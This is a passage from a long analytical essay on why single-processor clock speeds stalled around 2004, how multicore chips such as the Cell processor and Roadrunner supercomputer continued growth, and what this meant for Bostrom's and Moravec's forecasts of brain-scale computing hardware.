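Bostrom limited his extrapolation to the fifteen years from 1997 to 2012, but one version of Moore's law, that processor speed doubles every eighteen months, failed before half of that time had passed. Bostrom's statement of this rate was accurate when he wrote it. The National Research Council estimated that single-processor performance rose about 10,000-fold over the last two decades of the twentieth century, which matches that rate. Around 2004, clock speeds levelled off at a little over 3 gigahertz (GHz), and single-processor performance began to grow much more slowly. Manufacturers could still make transistors smaller, but they could no longer lower the voltage to match, so faster chips became too hot to cool cheaply.

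### Dennard scaling

All the electrical energy a chip uses ends up as heat, so a manufacturer who doubles the number of transistors on a chip has to halve the power each one uses or remove more heat. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM (1974) showed how to reduce the power each transistor uses. They divided the voltages and every dimension of the transistor, including the thickness of its insulating layer, by the same factor, k. They also made the concentration of the impurities that control how silicon conducts k times as high. This keeps the electric field inside the transistor the same, so the smaller transistor works as before.

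The effects on speed and power follow in four steps:

1. Each transistor takes up 1/k² of its old area, so k² times as many fit on the chip.
2. To switch, a transistor has to move a charge of C × V, where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, the charge stored per volt. Both fall by a factor of k, so the charge falls by k². The current falls by k. The delay is the charge divided by the current, so it falls by k, and the clock can run k times as fast.
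3. Power is voltage times current, so the power per transistor falls by k².
4. There are k² times as many transistors, each using 1/k² of the power, so the power per unit of area stays constant.

Chipmakers typically shrank transistors by a factor k of about 1.4 in each generation, because 1.4² is about 2. Each new generation of chips could then have twice as many transistors running 1.4 times as fast on the same power, or 2.8 times as many switching operations per second. If a generation takes two years, clock speed doubles every four years, while switching operations per second double about every 16 months. That is close to the 18 months House had estimated from the same two causes, more transistors and faster ones.

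Dennard and colleagues tested the rule by making transistors with k = 5, which shortened the channel between the two main terminals from about 5 micrometres to 1. With one exception, the small transistors behaved almost exactly like the large ones once the voltages and currents were divided by five.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold. Below the threshold, an energy barrier blocks most electrons. Heat gives electrons a range of energies, and a few always have enough to cross the barrier, so a small current leaks through even when the transistor is off. According to the National Research Council, this leakage grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts (mV) the threshold is lowered.

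Threshold voltages were once around 800 mV, and leakage was negligible. Dennard scaling lowers the threshold along with the other voltages. Three steps at k = 1.4 bring it to just under 300 mV, a drop of about 500 mV that multiplies leakage by about 100,000. Engineers could ignore the increase for years because leakage had started so low, but by the 90-nanometre generation, which Intel was selling in 2004, it had begun to affect the whole chip's power consumption.

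Once the threshold voltage stopped falling, the supply voltage could not fall much either. The current through a transistor is roughly proportional to the difference between the two, so lowering only the supply voltage slows the transistor.

Leakage was the exception to the scaling in Dennard's experiment. In their 1974 paper, Dennard and his colleagues wrote that this behaviour "does not scale as desired", and they considered dividing the temperature by k as well. For their transistor, that would have meant cooling the chip from room temperature to about 60 kelvins (−213 °C). Cold also lets electrons move more easily, which upsets the rest of the scaling. At the time, threshold voltages were about 2 volts, and leakage was mainly a concern for memory chips, which lose their data if too much current leaks away.

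Changing the material would not have solved the problem. Transistors made from carbon nanotubes or graphene also work by raising and lowering an energy barrier, so they leak for the same reason. The National Research Council cites a comparison of exotic materials in which the best one gained only about a factor of two at the same power, which is one doubling. Bostrom's induction required many doublings from new technologies.

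### Shrinking transistors at a constant voltage

The energy a transistor uses each time it switches is proportional to C × V². The table shows the effect of one step at k = 1.4 with and without a drop in voltage.

| | Voltage falls by k | Constant voltage, faster clock | Constant voltage, same clock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors per unit of area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | Unchanged |
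| Energy per switch | ÷ 2.8 | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | ÷ 2 | Unchanged | ÷ 1.4 |
| Power per unit of area | Unchanged | × 2 | × 1.4 |

At a constant voltage, the energy per switch falls only because the capacitance does. If the clock also runs 1.4 times as fast, each transistor uses as much power as before, and twice as many fit in the same area. A 100-watt chip becomes a 200-watt chip of the same size in one generation and a 400-watt chip in two, but the practical limit for air cooling was about 130 watts.

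If power cannot rise, switching operations per second can grow only as fast as the energy per switch falls. Operations per second then grow by a factor of 1.4 per generation instead of 2.8, whether the manufacturer uses the gain for more transistors or a faster clock. At two years per generation, their doubling time increases from 16 months to four years.

Manufacturers had held the voltage constant before without such trouble, keeping the supply at 5 volts in the late 1980s and early 1990s while the features on a chip shrank from 2 micrometres to 0.5. By the arithmetic above, a fourfold reduction at constant voltage and rising clock speed multiplies the power per unit of area by sixteen. But chips then used little power. In the early 1980s, a chip that used 7 watts was unusually hot, and most designers had since moved to CMOS, a type of circuit that uses power only while it is switching.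 That change cut power by a factor of more than 30, which was more than enough to offset the sixteenfold increase. By 2004, chips were close to the limit of air cooling, and engineers had no comparable saving ready.

Designers had also made the problem worse by raising clock speeds faster than transistors improved. They split the work on each instruction into more and shorter stages, as on an assembly line, so that less had to happen in each cycle. A cycle lasted 60 to 90 times the delay of a standard circuit at the end of the 1980s, but only 12 to 25 times by 2003 and 2004. This made clocks roughly four times as fast as they would have been with smaller transistors alone, but more switching per second also took more power. In a National Research Council comparison that adjusts for differences in manufacturing technology, Intel's Pentium 4 is about six times as fast as its much older i486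 and uses 23 times as much power.

Shortening the cycle could not continue for long, because very short cycles add heat and complexity without much extra performance. Someone who analysed clock speeds in 2000 the way Moore analysed component counts in 1975 would have found that two causes of growth, falling voltage and shorter cycles, were near their end.

Some engineers had studied the first of these well in advance. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a comment on an online forum, points to a 1995 paper by Davari, Dennard and Shahidi that gave guidelines for shrinking transistors up to 2004 and included a section on the "nonscalability of the threshold voltage". The comment argues that the industry knew about the limit long before it became critical, but was much less sure whether someone would find a way around it. That seems fair, since a forecaster could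 have seen from the physics that growth in clock speed was in danger, but not when it would stop.

### Intel's cancelled chips and the 20 GHz roadmap

In May 2004, Intel cancelled Tejas, its planned successor to the Pentium 4, and Jayhawk, a similar server chip. Both had a single processor, and Intel moved the engineers working on them to chips with two processors. Bill Kircos, an Intel spokesman, told eWeek that work on the two-processor chips had gone fast enough to make Tejas and Jayhawk unnecessary. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* attributed the decision to the difficulty of producing high-frequency chips with the 90-nanometre process and to those chips' power consumption.

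Intel brought its two-processor designs forward by 12 to 18 months, which it would have had less reason to do if single processors had still been getting much faster without using more power. Intel later acknowledged that it had hit a "thermal wall", according to the New York Times' *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004). Bernard Meyerson, a chief technologist at IBM, told the newspaper that "classical scaling is dead".

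The limit on clock speed was partly a matter of cost. In InternetNews' *Intel Changes Course on Desktop, Server Chips*, the analyst Gordon Haff said that Intel could most likely have overcome the engineering problems, but had come to see two processors as a workable alternative. Intel had recently changed how it numbered its products, to discourage customers from judging a processor by its clock speed. It then dropped a heavily promoted 4 GHz Pentium 4. *Pentium 4 upgrade is scrapped by Intel* reports that the replacement was to run at 3.8 GHz and have twice as much cache, the on-chip memory for frequently used data. Intel could still add transistors, but it was using them for memory, and the clock speed had almost stopped rising.

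The chip industry's planners had expected clock speeds to keep rising. *RISC daddy conjures Moore's Lawless parallel universe* (2008) describes a talk on this by David Patterson, a computer scientist at Berkeley. He showed that as late as 2005, the industry's roadmap projected speeds well above 20 GHz by 2013. A revised roadmap projected 5 GHz by 2007, then a rise towards 8 GHz. When Patterson spoke in November 2008, processors were still running at about 3 GHz. He said that he too had assumed clock speeds would keep rising within a 100-watt limit, and he called the assumption "faith-based science".

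Going from 3 GHz in 2005 to 20 GHz in 2013 requires clock speed to double about every three years. Under the popular rule of doubling every 18 months, it would have reached about 120 GHz. The planners had therefore assumed considerably slower growth than that, but their forecast was still several times too high.

### How much single processors slowed

Benchmark programs measure a processor's overall performance, which depends on its clock speed and how much work it does in each cycle. The National Research Council, citing a textbook by Patterson and John Hennessy, reports that single-processor performance on these programs grew by more than 50% a year for 16 years, then slowed substantially in the early 2000s. Growth of 50% a year doubles performance every 21 months and multiplies it by about 650 over 16 years.

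The Council's summary gives a starker comparison, with clock speeds growing about 100-fold per decade before 2004 and only twofold per decade afterwards. This overstates the break, because the two rates appear to measure different things. The twofold rate matches the clock speeds that the industry was by then forecasting. But earlier clock speeds had grown only 23-fold per decade, from about 5 MHz in the first IBM PC in 1981 to about 2 GHz in 2000. The 100-fold rate fits total performance, which also grew because processors did more in each cycle.

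The doubling time for clock speed alone went from about 26 months to ten years, still a drastic change. The summary also gives the shortfall against the old trend as tenfold in 2010 and 100-fold by 2020, but its two growth rates imply about 500-fold by 2020, and the clock speeds imply about 50-fold.

Doing more work in each clock cycle could not make up for the lost clock speed. Doubling the number of transistors in a processor raised its performance by only about 50%. Processors that could in theory finish four or six instructions per cycle averaged slightly more than one on many programs, according to the National Research Council. Many instructions must wait for the result of an earlier one, and extra circuits can't remove that wait.

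### Transistor counts kept growing

The density version of Moore's law continued to hold after 2004. The Council's 2011 report describes "unabated" growth in transistors per chip, with the number doubling every one and a half to two years. The Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million transistors, so doubling every two years would give about 1.3 billion by 2010. The report describes the chips of its day as having billions.

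Many people nevertheless concluded that the law had ended. An article on Hackaday, a website for electronics hobbyists, claims that it ended "sometime around 2005" for both transistor density and processor speed. The article relies on the Council's report, which supports the claim about speed but contradicts the one about density. The article also mentions Intel's delays in moving to 14- and 10-nanometre chips. Those delays do concern density, but they happened in the mid-2010s, so they are not evidence that the law had ended a decade earlier.

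In *The End of Moore's Law*, Brooks explains the growth in component counts by comparing a bit to a pile of sand on a table. A computer needs to detect only whether the pile is there, so engineers can halve its size repeatedly. Heat complicates this comparison. Electrons with enough energy to cross the barrier are like stray grains that blow onto the table, and halving the pile does not reduce their number. The pile has to stay large enough to stand out from them, even though the table has room for more piles.

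Dennard scaling was necessary for chips to become denser and faster at the same time without using more power. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues more broadly that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without it, because a chip with ever more transistors would eventually melt. This is persuasive for the period when manufacturers increased density and clock speed together, but transistor counts continued to double after Dennard scaling broke down. Manufacturers managed this by holding clock speeds down, lowering voltages slightly where they could, and putting many of the new transistors in cache, where most switch rarely.

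### Forecasting brain-scale hardware in 2005

In late 2005, a forecaster estimating when brain-scale hardware would arrive had to decide which of these trends to extend. A personal computer with one 3 GHz processor, finishing about one instruction per cycle, performed about 3 × 10^9 operations per second, 15 doublings short of Moravec's estimate of 10^14. Blue Gene/L, at 2.6 × 10^14, was 8.6 doublings short of Bostrom's upper estimate of 10^17.

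| Trend extended | Doubling time | Personal computer reaches 10^14 ops | Best supercomputer reaches 10^17 ops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-processor performance before 2004 | 18 months | 2028 | 2019 |
| Transistors per chip | 24 months | 2036 | 2023 |
| Switching operations at constant power and voltage | 4 years | 2066 | 2040 |
| Clock speed after 2004 | 10 years | 2156 | 2092 |

Changing the trend moves Moravec's date by more than a century, far more than the thousandfold disagreement about the brain did. Clock speed is the least relevant of the four trends because, as Bostrom had pointed out, a machine that imitates the brain can use more processors instead of faster ones. Chipmakers could supply more processors by using the extra transistors to put several on each chip. So when clock speeds stopped rising, this refuted the speed version of the law, which Bostrom had used to open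 his paper, but did not weaken his forecast much.

Power was a more serious threat because it affects the price version of Moore's law. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, running a $1,000 computer that uses 130 watts continuously for three years takes about $340 of electricity. If power doubles in each of the next two generations, the electricity costs about $1,370, more than the computer, even without the extra cooling. Computing per dollar can then grow only slowly unless each operation takes less energy, however cheap transistors become. In 2011 the Council reported that power was already limiting performance per dollar for many computers.

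The four-year doubling time is pessimistic because it assumes that voltages do not fall at all and that designers find no other savings. The Council estimated that simpler processors might use as little as a tenth of the energy per instruction that the fastest single-processor chips use. That saving equals 3.3 doublings and would make each date in that row about 13 years earlier, but designers could make it only once.

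## Multicore chips and the Cell processor

When heat stopped manufacturers from raising clock speeds, they used their extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. A multicore chip can do more work than a single processor, but only if programmers can divide the work among the cores. Bostrom had assumed in 1997 that dividing the work would be no obstacle for a machine that imitates the brain. The Cell processor, which Sony, Toshiba and IBM designed for the PlayStation 3, was an early and extreme test of how much computing a multicore chip could deliver.

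### Two slow cores for the power of one

The power a chip uses for switching is proportional to V² × f, where V is the supply voltage and f the clock speed. Martin, in *Power*, a set of university lecture slides, gives this relation and adds that transistors slow down roughly in proportion as the voltage falls. A designer who accepts a clock 20% slower can therefore lower the voltage by 20% too, and the core then uses

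0.8² × 0.8 = 0.512

of its former power. Two of these cores together use 1.02 times the power of the original and do up to 1.6 times the work. Getting 1.6 times the work from one core, by raising its clock and voltage, would take 1.6³ or about 4.1 times the power. Slides from 2008 by the chip designer Stefan Rusu list multiple cores among the ways to reduce active power.

The same arithmetic works for any number of cores. If n cores share a fixed amount of power, each runs at n^(−1/3) times the original speed, and together they do up to n^(2/3) times the work. Eight cores would each run at half speed and together do up to four times the work of the single fast core.

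The formula leaves out leakage. According to Martin, leakage power falls only in direct proportion to the voltage, so two cores at 80% of the voltage leak 1.6 times as much as one core did. If leakage made up a quarter of the original power, the two-core chip would use about 17% more power than the original chip. The voltage also has to stay above the transistors' threshold, which manufacturers could no longer lower much. Designers could therefore lower the voltage to add cores a few times, but not in every generation.

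Adding a second core also doubles the number of transistors needed. Those transistors were available because density was still increasing in line with Moore's law. Most of them had no better use, since doubling the transistors in a single processor raised its performance by only about 50%.

### Amdahl's law and the end of the free lunch

The factor of 1.6 applies to a program that keeps both cores busy all the time. Most programs have some steps that must wait for earlier ones. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out how severely these steps limit the gain. If a share p of a program's work can run in parallel and the rest cannot, then n cores speed it up by a factor of

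S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

A program that is 90% parallel runs 1/(0.1 + 0.9/8), or about 4.7, times as fast on eight cores as on one. Adding cores doesn't speed up the remaining tenth of the work, so the program can never run more than ten times as fast as it does on one core.

| Share of work that is parallel | 2 cores | 8 cores | 1,000 cores | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
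| 90% | 1.8 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 7.5 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 2.0 | 7.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

These figures assume that each core is as fast as the single core they replace. If two cores each run at 80% of the old core's speed, a program that is 90% parallel runs 1.45 times as fast as before, and one that is less than 40% parallel runs slower.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the task stays the same size, but people with a bigger computer often take on a bigger problem, and the parallel part usually grows faster than the rest. For example, someone simulating a fluid can use more cores for a finer grid, though a task like typing a letter doesn't grow in this way.

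In *The Free Lunch Is Over*, the software engineer Herb Sutter (2005) explained to programmers that for thirty years, designers had made processors faster through higher clock speeds, more work per cycle, and larger caches. All three sped up existing programs, so a programmer whose product ran slowly could wait for next year's computers. Sutter expected future gains to come from larger caches and from running several streams of instructions at once, on one core or several. Most desktop programs in 2005 used one core, so only the larger caches would speed them up without changes to the software.

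Sutter also warned against adding up the cores' clock speeds. Two 3 GHz cores do less than one 6 GHz core would, even on programs written to use both, because they have to coordinate their views of memory and sometimes wait for each other. He added that a second core might still help ordinary users by running background software, and jokingly gave spyware as the example.

Sutter thought Moore's law still held. Transistor counts were still climbing, and he expected total throughput to keep growing for some years, but programmers would have to do more of the work to benefit from it. He and James Larus wrote in ACM Queue, a computing magazine, that mainstream developers had managed to ignore parallel programming for 30 years, and that the new machines would force major changes in how they wrote software.

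Three years later, David Patterson was not sure they would succeed. According to *RISC daddy conjures Moore's Lawless parallel universe*, he asked an audience of supercomputing specialists whether a 64-core laptop would do more of the work people use laptops for than the 32-core one it replaced. "We'd all bet against that," he said, though the industry had bet that it would. His laboratory at Berkeley, funded largely by Intel and Microsoft, hoped to have about a tenth of programmers write the difficult parallel code so that other programmers could build on it.

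A brain simulation is a single program that programmers can rewrite for whatever hardware exists, so they have little reason to care whether Microsoft Word runs faster. But buyers of ordinary computers pay for most of the chip industry's development. The article on Patterson's talk ends by suggesting that customers might replace a machine only when it breaks. This is similar to Tuomi's reason for expecting the growth to stop, and to the levelling of funds that Bostrom mentioned in a note.

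### How the Cell worked

Games need a great deal of arithmetic of a repetitive kind, such as working out where thousands of points appear on the screen, and the Cell's designers gave most of the chip to that. It has one general-purpose core, which runs the operating system and hands out work, and eight simpler vector cores. A vector core applies one instruction to several numbers at once. In the Cell it handles four numbers in single precision, the 32-bit format, and can multiply and add in the same instruction. At 3.2 GHz the eight vector cores have a peak performance of

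8 cores × 4 numbers × 2 operations × 3.2 × 10^9 cycles per second = 204.8 × 10^9 FLOP/s,

or 204.8 GFLOP/s. An AMD Opteron, a good conventional processor of 2004, had a peak of 8.8 GFLOP/s, less than a twentieth as much.

Much of this advantage came from leaving out the cache found in conventional processors, along with the circuits that decide what to store in it. Each vector core can work only on what is in its 256 kilobytes of local memory, which must hold both its program and its data. The programmer has to write commands that copy data in from main memory and copy the results back. To keep a core busy, the program fetches the next block of data while the core works on the current one. This design simplifies the hardware and saves power, but the advantage disappears if the programmer cannot predict which data the program will need.

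The designers also gave up speed in double precision, the 64-bit format that most scientific work requires. A vector core can start a double-precision instruction only once every seven cycles, and the instruction handles two numbers instead of four. The chip's double-precision peak is therefore 14.6 GFLOP/s, a fourteenth of its single-precision peak of 204.8 GFLOP/s. This is a handicap for physics but probably not for imitating a brain, for which Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be enough.

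All this made the Cell very different from other chips, including those in other games consoles. In the talk *The Potential of the Cell Processor for Scientific Computing*, Williams (2006) contrasted it with the processor in Microsoft's rival Xbox 360, which had three identical general-purpose cores and ordinary caches. The Cell was about 30% larger, at 221 square millimetres against 168.

### From 490 chips to tens of thousands

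Moravec's estimate for the brain is 10^14 operations per second. A Cell chip's peak rate is 204.8 × 10^9 operations per second, so about 490 chips running at peak would match this estimate. That many consoles would fit in a large room. The peak rate assumes that all eight vector cores on a chip start a combined multiplication and addition in every cycle, on numbers that are already in place.

In *The Potential of the Cell Processor for Scientific Computing* (2006), Williams, Shalf and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory examined how much of the Cell's peak performance scientists could use. They compared the Cell with three other processors on four kinds of calculation. Their Cell results were mostly predictions, based on the cycles each piece of code would take and the time needed to move its data. They checked these predictions against a software simulator and a figure that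 IBM had published from a prototype. For *Scientific Computing Kernels on the Cell Processor* (2008), the group ran two of the four calculations on a real 3.2 GHz Cell. The table combines these later results with IBM's measurement.

| Calculation | Precision | GFLOP/s | Basis | Chips needed for 10^14 per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theoretical peak | Single | 204.8 | Arithmetic | 490 |
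| Multiplying large matrices | Single | 201 | Measured by IBM | 500 |
| Heat flow on a grid | Single | 65 | Measured | 1,500 |
| Fourier transform in two dimensions | Single | 40.5 | Predicted | 2,500 |
| Sparse matrix times a vector | Single | 3.6–4.3 | Predicted | 23,000–28,000 |
| Heat flow on a grid | Double | 7.2 | Measured | 14,000 |
| Sparse matrix times a vector | Double | 2.7–2.9 | Measured | 34,000–38,000 |

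The results depend on how often a program can reuse each number it fetches. In matrix multiplication, each number takes part in many operations, so the cores rarely wait. A sparse matrix is a table of mostly zeros, and the program stores only the nonzero entries. Each stored entry takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and then the program must fetch the next one from main memory.

Main memory delivers 25.6 billion bytes a second. A double-precision entry takes eight bytes, plus two to four bytes to record its position in the table, so at most about 2.6 billion entries can arrive each second. At two operations each, that limits the chip to about 5 GFLOP/s. Faster cores would hardly help, since doubling the clock speed in Williams and colleagues' model made single-precision sparse calculations only 6% faster.

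The sparse calculation is also the one most like a network of neurons. Each column of the table can stand for a neuron that sends signals, each row for one that receives them, and each stored entry for the strength of a synapse. Multiplying the table by a list of the neurons that have just fired then gives the total input to every neuron. The test matrices came from engineering, circuit design and finance. A brain simulation could use shorter numbers, and at six bytes per synapse the same memory could supply enough data for 8.5 GFLOP/s, still only 4% of the peak.

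Random access makes matters much worse because the Cell's main memory transfers data in blocks of 128 bytes, even if the program needs only eight. Williams and colleagues calculated that a simple program for sparse matrices might move 140 bytes for every two operations, which would limit it to 0.35 GFLOP/s. They avoided this by cutting the matrix into pieces small enough that the parts of the list each one needed would fit in local memory. This worked because the matrices had some structure. Whether it would work for a brain depends on how neatly the brain's wiring can be divided into such pieces.

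The Cell still did well against its rivals. It averaged about seven times the Opteron's speed on one set of sparse matrices and nearly five times on another, and was about twelve times as fast on heat flow in double precision. Its advantage in power efficiency was less certain. In 2006 the group estimated that the chip used about 40 watts, and calculated that it was over 200 times as efficient as Intel's Itanium 2 at multiplying matrices. Two years later, the group raised the power estimate to about 100 watts, based on the power used by IBM's Cell computers, and reduced the advantage to at least 85 times.

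Programmers needed time to reach this speed. The group's first program, for sparse matrices, took about a month, including learning how the chip worked, and was about 600 lines long. Two versions of the grid calculation took a week. Each needed about 250 lines of its own, plus 200 that they shared, compared with 15 on an ordinary processor. After that practice, the group took one day to write a single-precision version that reached 65 GFLOP/s. So a small team of experts could get good results from the Cell fairly quickly if the problem suited the chip. Sutter's ordinary programmers had much more to learn, since they were not yet using two identical cores.

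### Roadrunner and the end of the Cell

IBM's next version of the chip removed the main obstacle to scientific use, and Los Alamos National Laboratory used it in Roadrunner, which became the fastest computer in the world. According to IBM's *Breaking the petaflop barrier*, Roadrunner had 12,960 of the new Cell chips and 6,480 dual-core Opterons. In May 2008 it became the first computer to sustain a petaflop, or 10^15 FLOP/s. It reached 1.026 × 10^15 FLOP/s on the benchmark that TOP500's *June 2008* (2008) uses to rank supercomputers.

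OSTI's *Roadrunner Supercomputer Breaks the Petaflop Barrier* reports that this was 74.5% of the machine's peak double-precision speed. The peak was therefore about 1.38 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or roughly 106 GFLOP/s per Cell chip, including the Opterons' small contribution. The original Cell reached 14.6 GFLOP/s. In ADTmag's *IBM Computer Achieves Petaflop Performance* (2008), IBM's Dave Turek puts the improvement over the console's chip at five or six times, with little increase in power.

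The benchmark consists of solving a very large set of equations, which is mostly matrix multiplication, the task that suits the Cell best. But a couple of weeks later, according to ADTmag, Roadrunner also sustained a petaflop on one of the Energy Department's own applications.

Roadrunner led the ranking until 2009. Los Alamos shut it down on 31 March 2013, after less than five years. IBM never sold a version of the Cell with more vector cores, and Sony chose a chip with conventional cores and a graphics processor for the PlayStation 4, released in November 2013. Graphics processors also took over the Cell's role in supercomputers. China's Tianhe-1A, which used thousands of them, became the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2010.

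Like the Cell, a graphics processor has many simple arithmetic units and small local memories that programmers fill themselves. Its makers had a larger market, because anyone who played games on a personal computer needed one, and they could add more units with each generation. In 2009, J. Storrs Hall described for the Foresight Institute $500 worth of graphics hardware with about ten times the peak performance of the original Cell. Chipmakers continued to use transistors for many simple cores after the Cell disappeared.

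### Whether the Cell kept the price version on course

*You Are Here*, a blog post published on 13 October 2005 by a blogger who worked in robotics, says that Moore's law had seemed to be stalling until the Cell appeared. The post adds the chip to one of Moravec's charts, calls it ten times faster for its cost than anything else in its niche, and concludes that computers are on course to reach human-level capability by 2030. The blogger admits that the comparison is not quite fair, since Moravec plotted only general-purpose computers.

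The Cell's peak of 2 × 10^11 operations per second is nine doublings short of 10^14. At 18 months per doubling, closing that gap takes thirteen and a half years, which gives a date of 2019 rather than 2030. Anyone who believed the peak figure should therefore have moved Moravec's date several years earlier. Keeping the old date makes sense only if the peak overstates what the chip can do, in which case the Cell is weaker evidence that the trend had resumed.

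The cheaper PlayStation 3 model cost $499 at its US launch in November 2006. Sony disabled one of the eight vector cores so that it could use chips with a single fault. This reduced the peak to 179 GFLOP/s, or about 360 GFLOP/s per $1,000. Moravec put a personal computer of 1997 at a little over 100 MIPS. If that corresponds to 10^8 ops per $1,000, computing per dollar grew roughly 3,600-fold in nine years, doubling about every nine months, which is faster than anything in Moravec's data.

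The measured speed on sparse matrices implies much slower growth. A console with memory as fast as the test machine's should reach about 2.7 GFLOP/s, or 5.4 GFLOP/s per $1,000. That is a 54-fold increase since 1997, with a doubling time of 19 months. The console can therefore be evidence that growth had sped up dramatically or that it had continued at the usual rate, depending on which speed is used.

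Both figures are crude. Neither is adjusted for inflation, and both count an instruction as one floating-point operation. The 1997 machine would also have done worse on sparse matrices than its MIPS rating suggests. Sony sold the console below cost and expected to earn the money back on games, so $499 understates what the hardware cost to make.

Supercomputers offer a better test, which Bostrom himself proposed. The machine in his 1998 postscript, due in 2000, was to perform 10^13 ops for $85 million. EPFL's page on Roadrunner lists its cost as $100 million. Computing per dollar therefore rose 87-fold in eight years, from about 118,000 to 10.3 million operations per second. It doubled every 15 months, within the range of 12 to 18 months that Bostrom used, so the price version of Moore's law held even though clock speeds stopped rising during those years.

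Without the Cell, supercomputers would still have reached a petaflop within six months of Roadrunner. In November 2008 Jaguar, a Cray supercomputer built entirely from Opterons, also passed a petaflop. Jaguar used nearly three times as much power as Roadrunner, so the Cell's specialization saved a lot of electricity.

The Cell was arguably a one-time gain, because its designers removed the caches and most of the circuits that help a processor run unpredictable code, which can be done only once. For single-precision matrix multiplication, Williams and colleagues put the Cell at 26 times the Opteron's speed. That is 4.7 doublings, or seven years of growth at 18 months each. In double precision, the Cell was 3.7 times as fast, equivalent to less than three years of growth. A forecaster who extended a line through the Opteron and the Cell would have wrongly treated the gain from a change of design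 as a continuing rate of growth.

That argument seems right about the Cell but too pessimistic about simple cores in general. Once designers have switched to simple cores, each further doubling of transistors can double the number of cores, so peak performance can keep rising with density if power permits. The switch gives a one-time jump in performance, after which growth can continue at its own rate, but one chip isn't enough to estimate that rate. The improved Cell of 2008 doesn't help, because it fixed a weakness in double precision and left single-precision performance unchanged.

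### Whether a brain simulation divides so easily

Bostrom assumed that many moderately fast processors, connected in one box or over a fast local network, would be enough. He also thought that volunteers might one day run a huge brain simulation over the Internet, though he did not factor this into his predicted dates.

Amdahl's law gives him some support. The 490 chips have 3,920 vector cores, which can deliver at least half of their combined speed only if no more than about one part in 3,900 of the work is sequential. Few programs meet this condition, but a brain simulation plausibly could. At each moment every neuron responds only to signals that have already reached it, so a program can update all the neurons at once. A signal typically takes a millisecond or more to reach its target, so processors can work independently for about a millisecond of simulated time before exchanging results.

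The exchange is the harder part. Suppose a simulation spreads 10^11 neurons evenly over 490 chips, without regard to how they are connected. Each neuron has 5,000 synapses on Bostrom's figures, which is about ten for every chip, so each chip needs to hear about practically every spike in the brain. Naming the neuron that fired takes about five bytes. If neurons fire once a second on average, every chip has to take in

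10^11 spikes × 5 bytes = 500 billion bytes per second,

about twenty times what a Cell's main memory can deliver. At 0.1 spikes per second, the lower end of Carlsmith's range, the load is still twice as much as the memory can handle. At the 100 signals per second that Bostrom assumed, it is two thousand times too much. His premise about parallelism is much easier to defend if he was wrong about the firing rate.

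It is also easier to defend if the program takes advantage of the brain's layout. Many connections are short, and longer fibres tend to run in bundles to particular regions. If the programmer keeps connected neurons together, so that each neuron's targets lie on ten chips rather than 490, the load falls to about 10 billion bytes per second at one spike per second. The chips could handle that, though it would use a good part of their memory's capacity. Moravec had trouble with the Connection Machine because his problem didn't suit the machine, and its processors spent their time waiting for data from one another.

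In his 1998 postscript, Bostrom called the number of interconnections a bottleneck in building neural networks in hardware, and he welcomed a method for stacking chips for that reason. He did not consider what the bottleneck meant for his dates. The bottleneck also prevents the Internet scheme from running in real time. If messages between distant computers take 50 milliseconds and the processors have to exchange spikes for every millisecond of simulated time, the simulation runs at least fifty times slower than the brain, no matter how many volunteers join.

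Memory is a bigger problem. Moravec and Bostrom both relied on computers having about one byte of memory for each operation per second. The PlayStation 3 had 256 megabytes of main memory for a peak of 179 GFLOP/s, or less than two thousandths of a byte per operation per second. Storing the 10^14 bytes that Moravec allowed for the brain would take nearly 400,000 consoles, compared with 560 for the operations. A buyer could attach more memory to each chip, but a price per operation does not include that cost. The forecasts counted only arithmetic, and adding arithmetic units had become much cheaper than supplying them with data.

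In 2013, a Japanese and German team used 82,944 processors of Japan's K computer to simulate 1.73 billion neurons with 10.4 trillion synapses, about 1% of the brain's network. One second of the network's activity took 40 minutes to simulate, 2,400 times slower than real time, even though K could sustain about 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times Carlsmith's middle estimate for an entire brain. The team was testing how large a network it could fit, and connected the neurons at random, which is the worst case for communication. Better software could close some of the gap without new hardware. The work did divide among more than 80,000 processors, as Bostrom expected, but the simulation was still slow.

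## What has driven computing growth since 2005 and what limits it

Clock speeds have hardly risen since 2005, but computing power has kept growing through denser chips, specialized circuits, lower-precision arithmetic and larger budgets. The price version of Moore's law describes how much computing a fixed sum buys, so growth from larger budgets should be counted separately.

### Growth rates since 2005

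Transistor density kept to Moore's law, doubling every two years, for more than a decade after clock speeds stalled. According to *Silicon-based Josephson junction field-effect transistors enabling cryogenic logic and quantum technologies* (2025), this pace lasted until 2017, though the 14- and 10-nanometre generations took longer because they needed more manufacturing steps. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022) puts the doubling time at more than three years. Doubling every three years gives tenfold growth in a decade, compared with 32-fold for doubling every two years.

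Transistor counts per chip stayed closer to their earlier growth trend than density did. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019) found that counts were still growing exponentially, but that smaller transistors alone could not keep up with Moore's law. The largest graphics processors were gaining transistors partly because the chips were getting bigger. A bigger chip takes more silicon and is more likely to contain a defect, so making chips bigger does not make each transistor cheaper.

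The best recent figures on computing per dollar come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. It estimates that performance per inflation-adjusted dollar, measured across the AI chips sold each quarter, grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling about every 20 months. Growth was about 6% a year until mid-2024, then close to 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The rate is similar over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100 of 2016, which is a doubling every 21 months.

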